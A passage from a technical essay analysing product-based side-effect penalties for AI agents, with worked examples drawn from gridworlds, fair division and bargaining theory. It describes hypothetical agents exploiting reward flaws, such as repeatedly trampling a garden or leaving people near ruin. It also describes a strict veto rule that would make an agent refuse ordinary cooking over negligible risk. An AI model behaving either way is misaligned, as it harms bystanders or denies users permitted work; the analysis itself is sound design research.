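| Form of F | Ben at 4, estimate 0.01 too low | Ben at 0.01, estimate 0.01 too high | Ben at 0.01, estimate 0.01 too low |
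|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Geometric mean | −0.0075 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Log form | −0.0025 | +0.69 | minus infinity |

Under the log form, the same small error in Ben's value hardly matters when he is at 4 but dominates the result when he is at 0.01. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* notes that the plain product, unlike the geometric mean, has a bounded response to errors when all values lie between 0 and 1. This advantage is limited, because with many people the product is steady mostly by being tiny. A hundred people at 0.5 each have a product of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which could not outweigh a task reward unless the caring coefficient were enormous.

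The sensitivity of the geometric mean also slows learning. The same paper studies a learner that repeatedly picks from a fixed menu of actions and sees how each of N people fared. The learner's *regret* is its total shortfall in welfare compared with always using the best strategy. When welfare is the plain product, known algorithms keep regret growing roughly like the square root of the number of rounds T. When welfare is the geometric mean, regret grows roughly like T^((N−1)/N), and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in terms of T. With ten people, running for 100 times as many rounds multiplies regret by about 63 for the geometric mean, compared with about 10 for the product.

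Taking logarithms doesn't easily solve this. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) studies a related problem in which a learner wants good results in every round, so the geometric mean is taken over rounds instead of people. Replacing rewards with their logarithms would turn this into an ordinary averaging problem, but the logarithm of a reward between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily far below zero, and a bound on the error in the logarithm limits only the proportional error in the reward. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) reports that later researchers got close to the best possible result anyway, by trying all the options evenly for a while and then using a standard algorithm. But a ruined bystander can't recover the way a learner can after a bad round, and one would not want an agent to try all the options evenly around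 people close to ruin.

### An agent that never finishes

Alamdari and colleagues can guarantee that a considerate agent finishes its task because, without discounting, its total reward is minus infinity if it never finishes and finite if it does. With the log form, the total can also be minus infinity when the agent finishes. Suppose the agent can disinfect the kitchen, but disinfecting fails one time in a million and leaves the next cook with a value of 0. The agent's expected total is then minus infinity if it finishes, however carefully it cleans, and minus infinity if it never finishes. Disinfecting, not cleaning at all and wandering around the kitchen forever all tie, so the agent has no reason to choose disinfecting.

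Discounting makes the problem worse by limiting the penalty for never finishing. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that never finishes loses only 10 points in total. Discounting can't make an infinite loss finite, so any policy with a chance of leaving someone at zero still scores minus infinity, and the agent's best choice is to keep going forever.

Part of the guarantee survives. The best policy still finishes if at least one policy is sure to finish and has no chance of leaving anyone at zero, because that policy has a finite total. The plain product and the geometric mean keep the whole guarantee as long as no value is negative, because they score a zero as 0. The guarantee therefore fails for the one form of the product that forbids ruin, and it fails when every policy that is sure to finish carries even a remote chance of ruin.

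Minus infinity also breaks the arithmetic of Q-learning, which Alamdari and colleagues use to train their agents. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and moves it towards each new result. One mistaken zero in the forecast of Ben's value would be enough to make an estimate minus infinity, and no later result could bring it back up. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the next update would subtract one infinity from another and return an error value.

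### Veto or paralysis

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) addresses the same difficulty in planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A *dead end* is a state from which the goal can't be reached. In the paper's example, climbers on Mount Everest assign an infinite cost to death, and every route carries some risk of it. Every plan therefore has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them. The paper suggests choosing the lowest-cost plan among those with the highest probability of reaching the goal. It also shows that a high enough finite penalty for dead ends leads to the same choice.

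A designer could copy the idea by telling the agent to minimize the chance that anyone ends up at zero, and only then to consider its task and everyone's values. This would break the ties in the kitchen, since disinfecting is safer than not cleaning. On Everest, a safer route is also more likely to reach the summit, because the only way to fail is to hit a dead end. But with bystanders, the safest course is often to do nothing. An agent that strictly followed this rule would refuse to cook if cooking raised the risk of someone ending up at zero from one in a billion to two in a billion, however much its user wanted dinner.

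The case for an absolute veto is that some harms should be ruled out whatever the benefit. A designer can't foresee how large the task rewards will be, and a large enough reward will outweigh any finite penalty for ruining Ben. This is a good argument against plan C, where the agent is certain that it would ruin Ben. It is much weaker against a remote risk, because people impose remote risks on each other whenever they drive a car or light a stove.

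The log form's veto also has an odd cutoff. With a caring coefficient of 1, the agent will never bring Ben down from 10 to exactly zero, but bringing him down from 10 to a millionth lowers its score by only 16.1 points. Whether the agent rules out a plan or gives it a fairly small penalty can then depend on how a program rounds a small number. If people report their own values, Ben can block any plan by claiming that it would leave him with nothing. If he claims this about every plan, he takes away Ana's protection too, just as Cal's broken oven did.

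A large finite penalty for ruin avoids the paralysis, but it has to be very large to act as a veto. If cooking dinner is worth 10 points and the designer wants the agent to refuse any risk of ruin above one in a million, the penalty has to be 10 million points. The log form can't produce a penalty that large without a huge caring coefficient, because even a value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ has a logarithm of only about −691. Adding a constant to every value before taking logarithms, a common way to avoid the infinity, makes the penalty much smaller still. A designer who wants to strongly deter ruin has to set the penalty separately or directly limit how much any one person may lose.

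## Negative values and products of losses

Ana's and Ben's values have all been zero or more, but most values in the published gridworlds are negative, because each step subtracts a point and the best possible value is zero. Multiplying negative values can rank outcomes wrongly. For example, (−50) × (−6) = 300 is larger than (−10) × (−10) = 100, even though the first pair has the larger total loss.

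### The garden

In one of these gridworlds, which Alamdari and colleagues use again in their 2024 paper, the AI, Alice and Bob all want to get from the same corner to the same exit. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. The AI can walk around the garden, or it can give up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too. The AI's reward adds up the others' values, each multiplied by a coefficient, which is 1 for Bob. When Alice's coefficient is 0, the AI walks through the garden. At 1 it goes around, and at 10 it builds the fence.

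Suppose the path through the garden takes 6 steps and the path around it takes 10. Alice always goes around, and she loses 20 points for each person who walks through it.

| The AI's choice | AI's own reward | Alice | Bob | Sum for Alice and Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through | −6 | −50 | −6 | −56 | 300 |
| Go around | −10 | −30 | −6 | −36 | 180 |
| Build the fence and go around | −60 | −10 | −10 | −20 | 100 |

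With these numbers, adding the values reproduces the published behaviour. Going around is worthwhile once Alice's coefficient exceeds 0.2, and the fence is worthwhile once her coefficient exceeds 2.7.

The product reverses the ranking of the three choices. Walking through the garden has the highest product and also takes the fewest steps, and a larger caring coefficient strengthens the incentive to trample it. If each crossing upsets Alice again, a second one adds 20 × 6 = 120 to the product and takes the AI a few steps. Without discounting, the AI would always do better to cross the garden once more before finishing.

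A test with one bystander would not reveal this fault, because the product of a single value is that value. The workshop experiment had only one bystander, so the product would have worked as well as the sum.

### Two meanings of zero

For Ana and Ben, a value of zero means ruin, but in the garden Bob's value is zero once he has walked out of the exit, because he has no more steps to take. If Bob left before the AI started, his zero removes Alice's protection, just as Cal's broken oven removed Ana and Ben's, even though nothing bad has happened to Bob.

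A value function contains no information about why someone's rewards stopped. If the AI ran Bob over and the designer had modelled his death as a terminal state, his value would be 0, which is better than the −6 he gets by walking to the exit. This flaw affects the sum as much as the product. In the workshop, Alamdari and colleagues avoid it by deducting 100 points from an agent that cannot finish its task because it lacks the key.

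Other reward schemes avoid negative numbers. In the earlier design by Krakovna and colleagues, a task pays 1 point when someone reaches its goal and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, Bob's value would be 0.53 if the exit were 6 steps away, 0.35 if it were 10 steps away and 0 if the AI had blocked it. Zero again means ruin, but Bob's value is also 0 after he has reached the exit and collected his point. A designer could exclude people who have finished from the product, but would need something other than V to distinguish them from people who have been ruined.

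### Two losses make a gain

Negative numbers also appear when values are positive but the penalty measures harm as a change from doing nothing. Subtracting plan N's values of 10 and 10 from those of the other plans gives the following changes, sorted by product, highest first.

| Course of action | Change for Ana | Change for Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | −9.9 | −9.9 | −19.8 | 98.01 |
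| Plan B | −4 | −3.5 | −7.5 | 14 |
| Plan A | −1 | −6 | −7 | 6 |
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 20 | −10 | 10 | −200 |

Plan D, which ruins both people, ranks first, and doing nothing ranks below every plan that harms both. Changing the units would not expose this error, because scale invariance holds for utilities of any sign.

With more bystanders, the sign of the product depends on whether the number of losers is odd or even. The table shows some possible changes for three people.

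| Changes | Number of losers | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2, 2, −1 | 1 | −4 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2, −5, −5 | 2 | 50 |

An agent that has harmed one person can raise its score from −4 to 2 by harming a second. Making both losses five times as large raises the score to 50, well above the 8 for helping everyone. When an odd number of people lose, larger gains for the others lower the score. Reducing Ana's gain under plan C from 20 points to 1 would raise the product from −200 to −10.

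With the log form, a program would normally report an error, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The geometric mean can hide the problem. For plan D it is √98.01 = 9.9, which looks like a good score.

### Minimizing the product of losses

Suppose the penalty is the product of the losses, each written as a positive number. Plan D then correctly has the largest penalty, 98.01, but plan C has none. Ana loses nothing under plan C, so if her gain counts as a loss of zero, the product is 0 × 10 = 0, the same as for doing nothing. The agent would therefore ruin Ben for any positive task reward, whereas with the plain product of values it would need a reward of more than 100 points.

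The problem gets worse as the group grows. If one of 100 bystanders is unaffected, the penalty is zero whatever happens to the other 99. Most plans leave somebody unaffected, so the penalty would usually be zero.

Even when everyone loses something, the product of losses favours uneven splits. Suppose Ana and Ben must lose 10 points in total under a plan. The penalty is largest, at 25, when they lose 5 each. Losses of 2 and 8 give 16, and losses of 1 and 9 give 9. If one person bears the whole loss, the penalty is zero.

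On a graph with Ana's loss on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, the possible splits form a straight line from one axis to the other. Points with the same product form a hyperbola that bows towards the origin. The hyperbola for 25 touches the line at its midpoint, and hyperbolas for smaller products cross the line closer to its ends. Moving away from the midpoint therefore lowers the product, which reaches zero at the axes. With gains instead of losses, the same graph shows why maximizing the product gives an even split.

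The log form has the same effect, because it gives each point more weight when the number is small. At losses of (2, 8), slightly reducing Ana's loss lowers the sum of logs by about ½ per point, while adding the same amount to Ben's raises it by only about ⅛ per point. The weighting that favours the person with the least when applied to gains therefore favours Ana here, because she has lost the least.

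Boodaghians, Ray Chaudhury and Mehta (2021), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, explain that standard optimization methods for minimizing the product of losses push the smallest loss to zero. They call the resulting outcomes economically meaningless because nothing guarantees that they are fair or efficient. The log of the product goes to minus infinity at these points, which Ray Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2024) call "poles" in *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*. An agent whose penalty was the sum of the logs of the losses would get an infinite bonus for leaving one person entirely unharmed, whatever it did to the others. Requiring every loss to be at least 0.01 would not help much, because the agent would then split a total loss of 10 into 0.01 and 9.99.

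### What the theory of dividing chores found

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they extended fair division from goods, such as heirlooms, to chores. One standard solution is the *competitive division*. For goods, everyone gets the same budget of play money, and prices are set so that nothing is left over when each person buys their favourite bundle within that budget. For chores, each chore pays a wage and everyone must earn the same amount. Each person picks the least unpleasant bundle that earns it, and wages are set so that every chore gets done. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because they could have chosen it themselves.

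For goods, the competitive division is the one that maximizes the Nash product (Eisenberg and Gale, 1959). *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) proves the counterpart for chores, for preferences in which doubling a bundle doubles its benefit or loss. An efficient division in which everyone bears some loss is competitive exactly when it is a *critical point* of the product of the losses, where the curve of equal products and the set of possible outcomes share a tangent line. A critical point can be a local maximum, a local minimum or neither.

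In one of their examples, two people share three divisible chores. The first person's costs for the chores are 1, 3 and 1, and the second person's are 2, 1 and 1. The table shows the efficient divisions from one extreme to the other.

| First person's cost | Second person's cost | Product | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | yes, the highest point |
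| 2 | 1 | 2 | yes, a local minimum |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 | yes, a local maximum |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no |

Minimizing the product picks one of the extremes, where one person does everything. Bogomolnaia and colleagues instead suggest choosing the efficient division with the highest product of costs, which here gives each person a cost of 1.5. They don't offer a specific ethical argument for this choice. It almost always picks a single division, which is useful because the number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially. One of their examples, with six people and five chores, has 31 competitive divisions.

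However, *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) shows that with at least four people and two chores, no rule that always selects one efficient and envy-free division can vary continuously with people's preferences. A tiny error in estimating what someone dislikes can therefore abruptly change which division the rule selects.

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*. If a formula combines people's raw costs and gets worse when everyone's cost rises, it can't always lead to an envy-free division of chores. Suppose two flatmates share four divisible chores. The first flatmate's cost is 1 for each chore, while the second's is 1 for the easy chore and 4 for each of the three hard ones. In any envy-free division, the first bears a cost of at least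 1.5 and the second at least 5. If the first instead does the three hard chores and the second does the easy one, their costs are 3 and 1. A formula that picks an envy-free division must rate it at least as good as (3, 1). Costs of (1, 3) would be lower for both flatmates than in any envy-free division, so the formula must rate (1, 3) better than (3, 1). But if the flatmates swap preferences, the same argument requires (3, 1) to be better than (1, 3). The proof also rules out formulas that guarantee only approximate envy-freeness, however loose the approximation.

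For chores that can't be split, nobody has found a counterpart to the Nash product method that Caragiannis and colleagues analysed for goods. However, Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that an efficient division always exists in which nobody would envy anyone else after dropping one of their own chores. The proof uses a division that minimizes a weighted sum of people's disutilities, with a weight for each person. The weights resemble separate caring coefficients for each bystander, but they depend on the chores and people involved, so a designer couldn't fix them in advance.

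### What carries over to bystanders

Chores have to be done by someone, whereas an AI agent can usually avoid harm by doing nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues distinguish these cases. If some outcome makes everyone better off than the starting point, the competitive outcome maximizes the product of the gains. If nobody can gain without someone else losing, the competitive outcome leaves everyone at the starting point. Critical points of the product of losses matter only when nobody can avoid sharing a burden. The theorem concerns divisible items, so the distinction is only a useful guide for an agent with a few separate plans.

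Suppose that doing nothing and plan C are unavailable, and the agent must choose among A, B and D. A designer who followed the suggestion for chores would first discard D, because both people are better off under A or B. Of those two, B has the higher product of losses, 14 against 6, and spreads the harm more evenly. It also has the higher product of values. Discarding D first is critical, because an agent that maximized the product of losses over all three plans would choose D.

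The most practical idea from this literature may be to divide each person's loss by the worst loss they could suffer. Eckart and colleagues divide each person's cost by the cost of doing every chore, then minimize the sum of the squares or of a higher power. With two people and indivisible chores, this always gives an efficient division in which neither person would envy the other after dropping one chore. The guarantees are weaker with more people. For Ana and Ben, who can each lose 10, the sum of squared fractions is 0.28 for plan B, 0.37 for A, 1 for C and 1.96 for D. Doing nothing scores 0 and ranks first. Changing Ben's unit leaves the fractions unchanged, so the ranking is scale invariant, but the designer has to know each person's worst possible loss.

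### Capping values at the start

The capped version of F, which counts no value above its starting level, may stop Ana's gain from affecting the score for Ben's loss, but it doesn't fix the product when values are negative. In the garden example, Bob still walks over the flowers if the AI does nothing, so the starting values are −30 for Alice and −6 for Bob. With the cap, walking through the garden has a product of (−50) × (−6) = 300, and going around has (−30) × (−6) = 180. The fence improves Alice's value to −10, but the cap returns it to −30, and Bob's detour leaves him at −10, so the fence also scores 300. Going around, the only choice that harms neither of them, ranks last.

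Any harm makes the product larger whenever the number of bystanders is even and all the starting values are negative, because under the cap each value either stays where it started or moves further from zero.

Capping the changes from doing nothing at zero does not help either. Ana's gain of 20 under plan C becomes 0, so C's product rises from −200 to 0 and ties with doing nothing. Plan D still comes first with 98.01. If the agent minimizes the product of losses, plan C's penalty is zero because of the cap. Without the cap, Ana's gain would count as a loss of −20 and the product would be −200, so ruining Ben would score better than doing nothing.

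The cap does help when all values are positive. The outcome (1, 100) no longer ties with doing nothing, because Ben's 100 counts as 10 and the product drops from 100 to 10. Any plan that harms someone then scores below doing nothing, however much others gain. To use the cap in the garden, the designer would first have to set the zero low enough that Alice's and Bob's values stay positive even after the worst the AI could do to them.

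## Choosing the disagreement point

The disagreement point is the list of reference values subtracted before multiplying. A designer can make the garden's negative values positive by setting it low enough. The term comes from bargaining theory, where it means what each side gets if they fail to make a deal.

Suppose two business partners can earn 10 points together, and neither earns anything if they can't agree on how to share them. Nash's bargaining rule picks the split that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal, so each partner gets 5. Suppose instead that the first partner could earn 4 on her own. If she gets x from the deal, her gain is x − 4, and the product (x − 4)(10 − x) is largest at x = 7. She gets more because she has less to lose if the deal fails. The disagreement point also rules out some deals, since neither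 partner would accept less than they could get without one.

Ana and Ben do not bargain with the AI and can't veto its plans, so there are no talks whose breakdown would define their disagreement point. The designer has to choose it, and that choice determines what the product protects.

### Unit and zero together

Suppose we put Ben on a new scale, V′ = aV + b, where a is positive. If his reference value d moves with it, so that d′ = ad + b, then

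V′ − d′ = (aV + b) − (ad + b) = a(V − d)

The b cancels and only the factor a remains, which doesn't affect the ranking.

For example, doubling Ben's values and adding 3 changes his values for plans A and B from 4 and 6.5 to 11 and 16, and moves his reference value from 0 to 3. The products are then 9 × 8 = 72 for A and 6 × 13 = 78 for B, so B still leads. If the designer mistakenly leaves his reference value at 0, the products are 99 and 96, and A leads.

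Rescaling Ben's value function also rescales any reference value that comes from a state or an outcome, such as "Ben's value if the AI does nothing", because the same function produces it. It leaves a fixed number, such as 5, unchanged.

Some reference point is necessary. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026), a paper on sharing out cuts in solar power, cites a classical result by Sen and others that no satisfactory ranking is possible without extra information if each person's unit and zero are both arbitrary. If Ana prefers plan A and Ben prefers plan B, we can choose their scales so that Ana has 1 under A and 0 under B, while Ben has 0 under A and 1 under B. We can rescale every other conflict between them to the same four numbers, including one in which Ana stands to gain a biscuit and Ben to lose his home. A rule based only on those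 numbers has to settle every conflict in the same way. It can't call them all ties, because making one outcome slightly better for both people would have to break the tie. So either Ana or Ben would win every time. A disagreement point adds a third number for each person, which is enough to distinguish the conflict over the biscuit and the home from one with more equal stakes.

### How much hangs on the choice

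With both reference values at 0, plan B beats plan A by 39 to 36. If Ana's reference value rises to d and Ben's stays at 0, plan A scores (9 − d) × 4 and plan B scores (6 − d) × 6.5. Both score 31.2 at d = 1.2, and plan A scores higher above that. Ana's circumstances under each plan don't change. But she loses 3 points in moving from A to B, which is a third of her 9-point gain under plan A when her reference value is 0, and half of her 6-point gain when it is 3.

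A higher zero therefore gives a person more weight. If Ana's zero were at −1,000, pushing her from 10 to 0 would count as a loss of about 1%, and a gain for Ben of slightly more than 1%, from 10 to just over 10.1, would be enough to raise the product.

The disagreement point also moves the difficulties near zero to each person's reference value. The log form now rules out any outcome that leaves someone exactly at that value. Below it, products can have the wrong sign, as they did for losses, so the designer has to exclude every outcome that leaves anyone below their reference value before comparing the rest.

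The table gives the scores of plans A and B under six candidate disagreement points. The last two rows rest, respectively, on the assumptions that Ana could secure 3 on her own and Ben could secure nothing, and that some norm entitles each of them to 3.

| Where each person's zero lies | Ana, Ben | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 10, 10 | below the point | below the point |
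| The starting state | 10, 10 | below the point | below the point |
| Each person's own worst outcome | 0.1, 0 | 35.6 | 38.35 |
| One worst outcome for everyone | 0, 0 | 36 | 39 |
| What each person can secure alone | 3, 0 | 24 | 19.5 |
| A minimum entitlement | 3, 3 | 6 | 10.5 |

### Doing nothing and the starting state

Setting the zero at the outcome where the AI does nothing protects everything a bystander would have had without the AI. This choice is close to the ordinary idea of harm and is the strictest of the six. It requires forecasting how Ana's and Ben's lives would have gone without the AI.

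The outcome of doing nothing works badly as the disagreement point in a Nash product. Plans A, B and D all leave both people below it, so the designer has to exclude them, and the rule can't rank a plan that inconveniences people above one that ruins them. A harmless plan that raises Ana to 30 and leaves Ben at 10 scores 20 × 0 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Most harmless plans leave somebody unaffected, so most of them would tie. This rarely matters in bargaining, because people negotiate when everyone stands to gain, but a cooking robot usually can't benefit the neighbours.

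"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define once the AI has begun acting. A robot that stops moving while the stove is on is doing nothing in one sense, but a fire may start.

The starting state is much easier to use, since the capped version of F already needs each person's value there. It gives the same numbers in the table only because nothing else changes while the AI works. Suppose Ana's frozen dessert is melting, and her value will drop from 10 to 6 by the end of the task whatever the robot does. If the starting state is the disagreement point, a robot that never touches the dessert appears to have harmed her. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a plumber is on the way and will raise Ben from 4 to 10, a robot that locks the plumber out leaves Ben at his starting value of 4 and appears to have done him no harm.

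With either point, the Nash product also doesn't depend on how well off people were to begin with. If Ana starts at 100 and Ben at 1, the product is 6 whether she gains 3 and he gains 2, or she gains 2 and he gains 3. The extra weight goes to whoever has gained least, even if someone else has less.

### Each person's worst outcome

The most developed proposal sets each person's zero at the outcome they find worst. In *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, Sprumont (2018) considers a group whose members differ in what they want and in how likely they think various events are. The group has to rank *acts*, which are courses of action whose results depend on events nobody controls. For each person, Sprumont takes a utility function whose lowest value, over the outcomes relevant to the decision, is 0. He then multiplies together everyone's expected utilities from an act, each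 calculated with that person's own probabilities. In the general version, he first raises each expected utility to a power, which may depend on the members' probabilities but not on how much anyone likes the outcomes.

The argument for this rule rests on an axiom that Sprumont calls *Independence of Harmless Expansions*. The axiom requires the group's ranking of the old acts to stay the same when new outcomes are added to the list of relevant ones, provided every person finds each new outcome at least as good as the worst one already on the list. Sprumont proves that his weighted products are the only rules that satisfy this axiom together with two milder conditions. The first is that the group prefers one act to another if every member does, and is indifferent if every member is. The second is that small changes in utilities never cause a jump in the ranking.

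The axiom fixes each person's zero but not their unit, so the ranking must be the same for every choice of units. This property is called scale invariance, and an older theorem shows that the ranking must then use a product. Sprumont points out that this reverses the order of Nash's own argument, which assumes scale invariance from the start instead of deriving it.

His example concerns medical research on two diseases. Patient 1 has the first disease and patient 2 has the second. Each cares only about the treatment for their own disease, which is worth 0 if there is none, ½ if it is good and 1 if it is excellent. A rival rule, *relative utilitarianism*, rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the results. Under that rule, a good treatment for the first disease alone ties with a good treatment for the second alone, at ½ each. Now suppose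 researchers learn that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible. A good treatment is then patient 2's best outcome, so its rescaled value doubles to 1, and treating the second disease alone beats treating the first alone by 1 to ½. Relative utilitarianism's ranking of the two good treatments therefore depends on whether an excellent one is possible, while under the product they tie either way.

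The example supports the axiom better than it supports the product. The two options tie under the product only because each leaves one patient at zero, and treating no one would tie with them too. The axioms permit these ties because they require the group to prefer one act to another only when every member does.

The axiom covers only harmless additions. Adding an outcome worse than someone's previous worst moves that person's zero, which can change the ranking of the existing plans. The table shows what happens to plans A and B as the list of possible plans grows.

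| Possible plans | Worst for Ana, Ben | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, B | 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| N, A, B, C | 6, 0 | 12 | 0 |
| N, A, B, D | 0.1, 0.1 | 34.71 | 37.76 |
| All five | 0.1, 0 | 35.6 | 38.35 |

If the list contains only N, A and B, plan A is Ben's worst outcome and plan B is Ana's, so both plans score zero. Adding plan C gives A the highest score, and adding plan D instead gives B the highest score, even though the agent may not intend to carry out C or D.

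Sprumont argues that the worst relevant outcome is often easier to identify than the best. That seems right for medical research, where the worst case is no treatment, but doubtful for an AI agent, because the worst it could do to someone depends on its abilities. If a software update gives the robot access to Ana's bank account, her worst possible outcome gets worse, and the choice between plans A and B may change even though neither involves the account.

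*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same choice of zero in a method for training AI models from human judgements. The method learns a separate reward function for each of several parties from data on which of two responses each party preferred. These comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so each party's zero is arbitrary. For every prompt, the method subtracts each party's reward for its worst response from that party's other rewards, then chooses the policy with the highest expected product of these differences. The chosen policy does not depend on the unit or zero of any party's reward. The paper also mentions the reward under some reference policy as an alternative zero.

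The worst response may be a poor choice of zero. Among all possible responses to a prompt, the worst is likely to be abuse or gibberish that no candidate policy would produce. A party that detests abuse far more than it cares about the differences between sensible answers would have a very low zero, so, like Ana with her zero at −1,000, it would have little influence on the choice among those answers. A later version of the paper replaces the subtraction with one fixed constant added to every reward, and acknowledges that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

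### Moral theories as bargainers

The same difficulty arises when the bargainers are not people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ask what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and maximize the product of the theories' gains over their disagreement values, with each gain raised to the power of the person's *credence* in that theory, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. They admit that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The disagreement point therefore has to be chosen so that the whole method gives sensible advice, and a designer with bystanders has to choose it the same way.

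Their candidates include doing nothing, the lowest level each theory assigns to any available option, and the *random dictator*, which picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. With equal odds for Ana and Ben, the random dictator would choose plan C, Ana's favourite, half the time and doing nothing, Ben's favourite, the other half. The expected values are 20 for her and 5 for him. No single plan gives both of them that much, so this point would be useless in a penalty.

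Taking the lowest levels has the weakness already seen with plans C and D. In one of their examples, a grant-maker divides his credence between a theory that counts all sentient animals and a theory that counts only humans. He has four applications, with these scores:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
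| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine tests on rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the rat experiments, but with equal credences, who gets the money depends on whether they are on the list. If they are, the lowest levels are −50 and 0, and cash wins with a Nash product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. Without them, the lowest levels are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with 5 × 9 = 45, against 0 for cash.

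Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest levels only from options that no other option dominates. This solves the grant-maker's problem, but it doesn't work for a side-effect penalty. In our example, doing nothing dominates A, B and D, which leaves N and C and puts the disagreement point at (10, 0). Plan A then scores −1 × 4 = −4, plan B scores −26, and plan D, which ruins both people, scores −0.99, the highest of the three. The grant-maker needs only the best option, but a penalty also has to rank the harmful plans against each other, because the task reward can make any of them attractive to the agent.

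With some disagreement points, a theory that the person hardly believes can also determine the decision. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that rates two options 1 and 0 and rates disagreement at −1,000. The other theory, with 1% credence, rates the options 0 and 1 and disagreement at −0.1. The product favours the second option, because the first theory rates both options so far above disagreement that the difference between them is negligible by comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find their approach somewhat more resistant to takeover by improbable theories than maximizing expected moral value, but the protection depends on the disagreement point.

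The result also depends on how many decisions share one disagreement point. In another of their examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories, one that gives most weight to preventing extinction and one that gives most weight to not killing. If she treats the two choices as a single problem, the method has her let two die and fund work on extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If she treats them separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. A household robot that sets a new disagreement point for each chore could likewise miss arrangements that would be better for everyone over the whole day.

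### One worst outcome for everyone

Kaneko and Nakamura avoided separate zeros in their 1979 paper. According to Sprumont, they considered only problems in which all individuals agree on the worst outcome, and multiplied the gains in utility over that outcome. Ana's worst outcome is plan D and Ben's is plan C, so a designer who wanted a common disagreement point would have to add an outcome at least as bad for each of them as their worst plan, such as their deaths. With that outcome at zero on both scales, the products are the original 36 and 39.

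Adding a fixed catastrophe, such as death, makes the disagreement point stable. The robot's new abilities don't move it unless they allow something worse than death, and no outcome has a negative value as long as nobody considers it worse than death. But the designer has to know how far above death each ordinary outcome lies, and most household harms leave people very far above it. The product then behaves almost like a weighted sum, with each person's weight equal to one divided by their distance from death. The weights therefore depend on whose death would be the greater loss, which is the kind of comparison between people that the product was supposed to avoid, and the person with more to live for gets the smaller weight.

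Contributors to AI safety forums have proposed the same point for an AI that serves many users at once, because everyone might well die if nobody builds a safe system. This ensures only that each user gets an outcome at least as good as death. One contributor worries that famous people whom millions would like to see suffer could get an outcome that is better than death but still very bad. The suggested fix is to bargain in two rounds. In the first, each user's preferences count as though everyone else's experiences were already ideal, which removes any wish to see others suffer. The result becomes the disagreement point for the second round, which uses the users' full preferences.

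### What a person can secure alone

Game theorists often set the disagreement point at each player's *maximin* payoff, the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do. This choice suits real bargaining because nobody has to accept less. But calculating the payoff requires a complete list of what everyone can do, and one forum contributor doubts that such a list exists for an AI with several users.

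If the "others" include a capable AI, the guarantee is low. The AI can push Ana down to 0.1 with plan D and Ben down to 0 with plan C, so neither can secure more than that. Each person's maximin value is therefore at or below their worst outcome among the plans.

A designer could set the disagreement point at what each person could secure without the AI. Suppose Ana has a kitchen of her own and could secure 3, while Ben depends on the shared one and could secure nothing. Plan A then has a higher Nash product than plan B, 24 to 19.5, and Ben ends up with 4 instead of 6.5. Ana's ability to walk away would get her a better deal in a negotiation, but in a side-effect penalty it shifts the harm onto the person who has nowhere else to cook, which is hard to justify.

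### A minimum entitlement

The disagreement point can also represent what people have a right to. Matt and colleagues apply this idea to rooftop solar panels, which can produce more power on a sunny day than the local grid can carry, so the operator has to make households cut back. They show that several existing schemes for doing this differ mainly in their reference levels. Measuring from zero generation implies that households have no entitlement, while measuring from a household's own demand gives it a right to use its own power. A third scheme measures from full output minus a cut of the same size for everyone.

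Suppose two households can each generate 6 kilowatts. The first uses 1 and the second uses 3, and the grid can carry 4 kilowatts of exports, so together they can generate 8. If the operator measures each household's gain from zero generation and maximizes the product of the gains, each may generate 4. If the operator instead measures each gain from the household's own demand, each may export 2, so the first generates 3 and the second 5.

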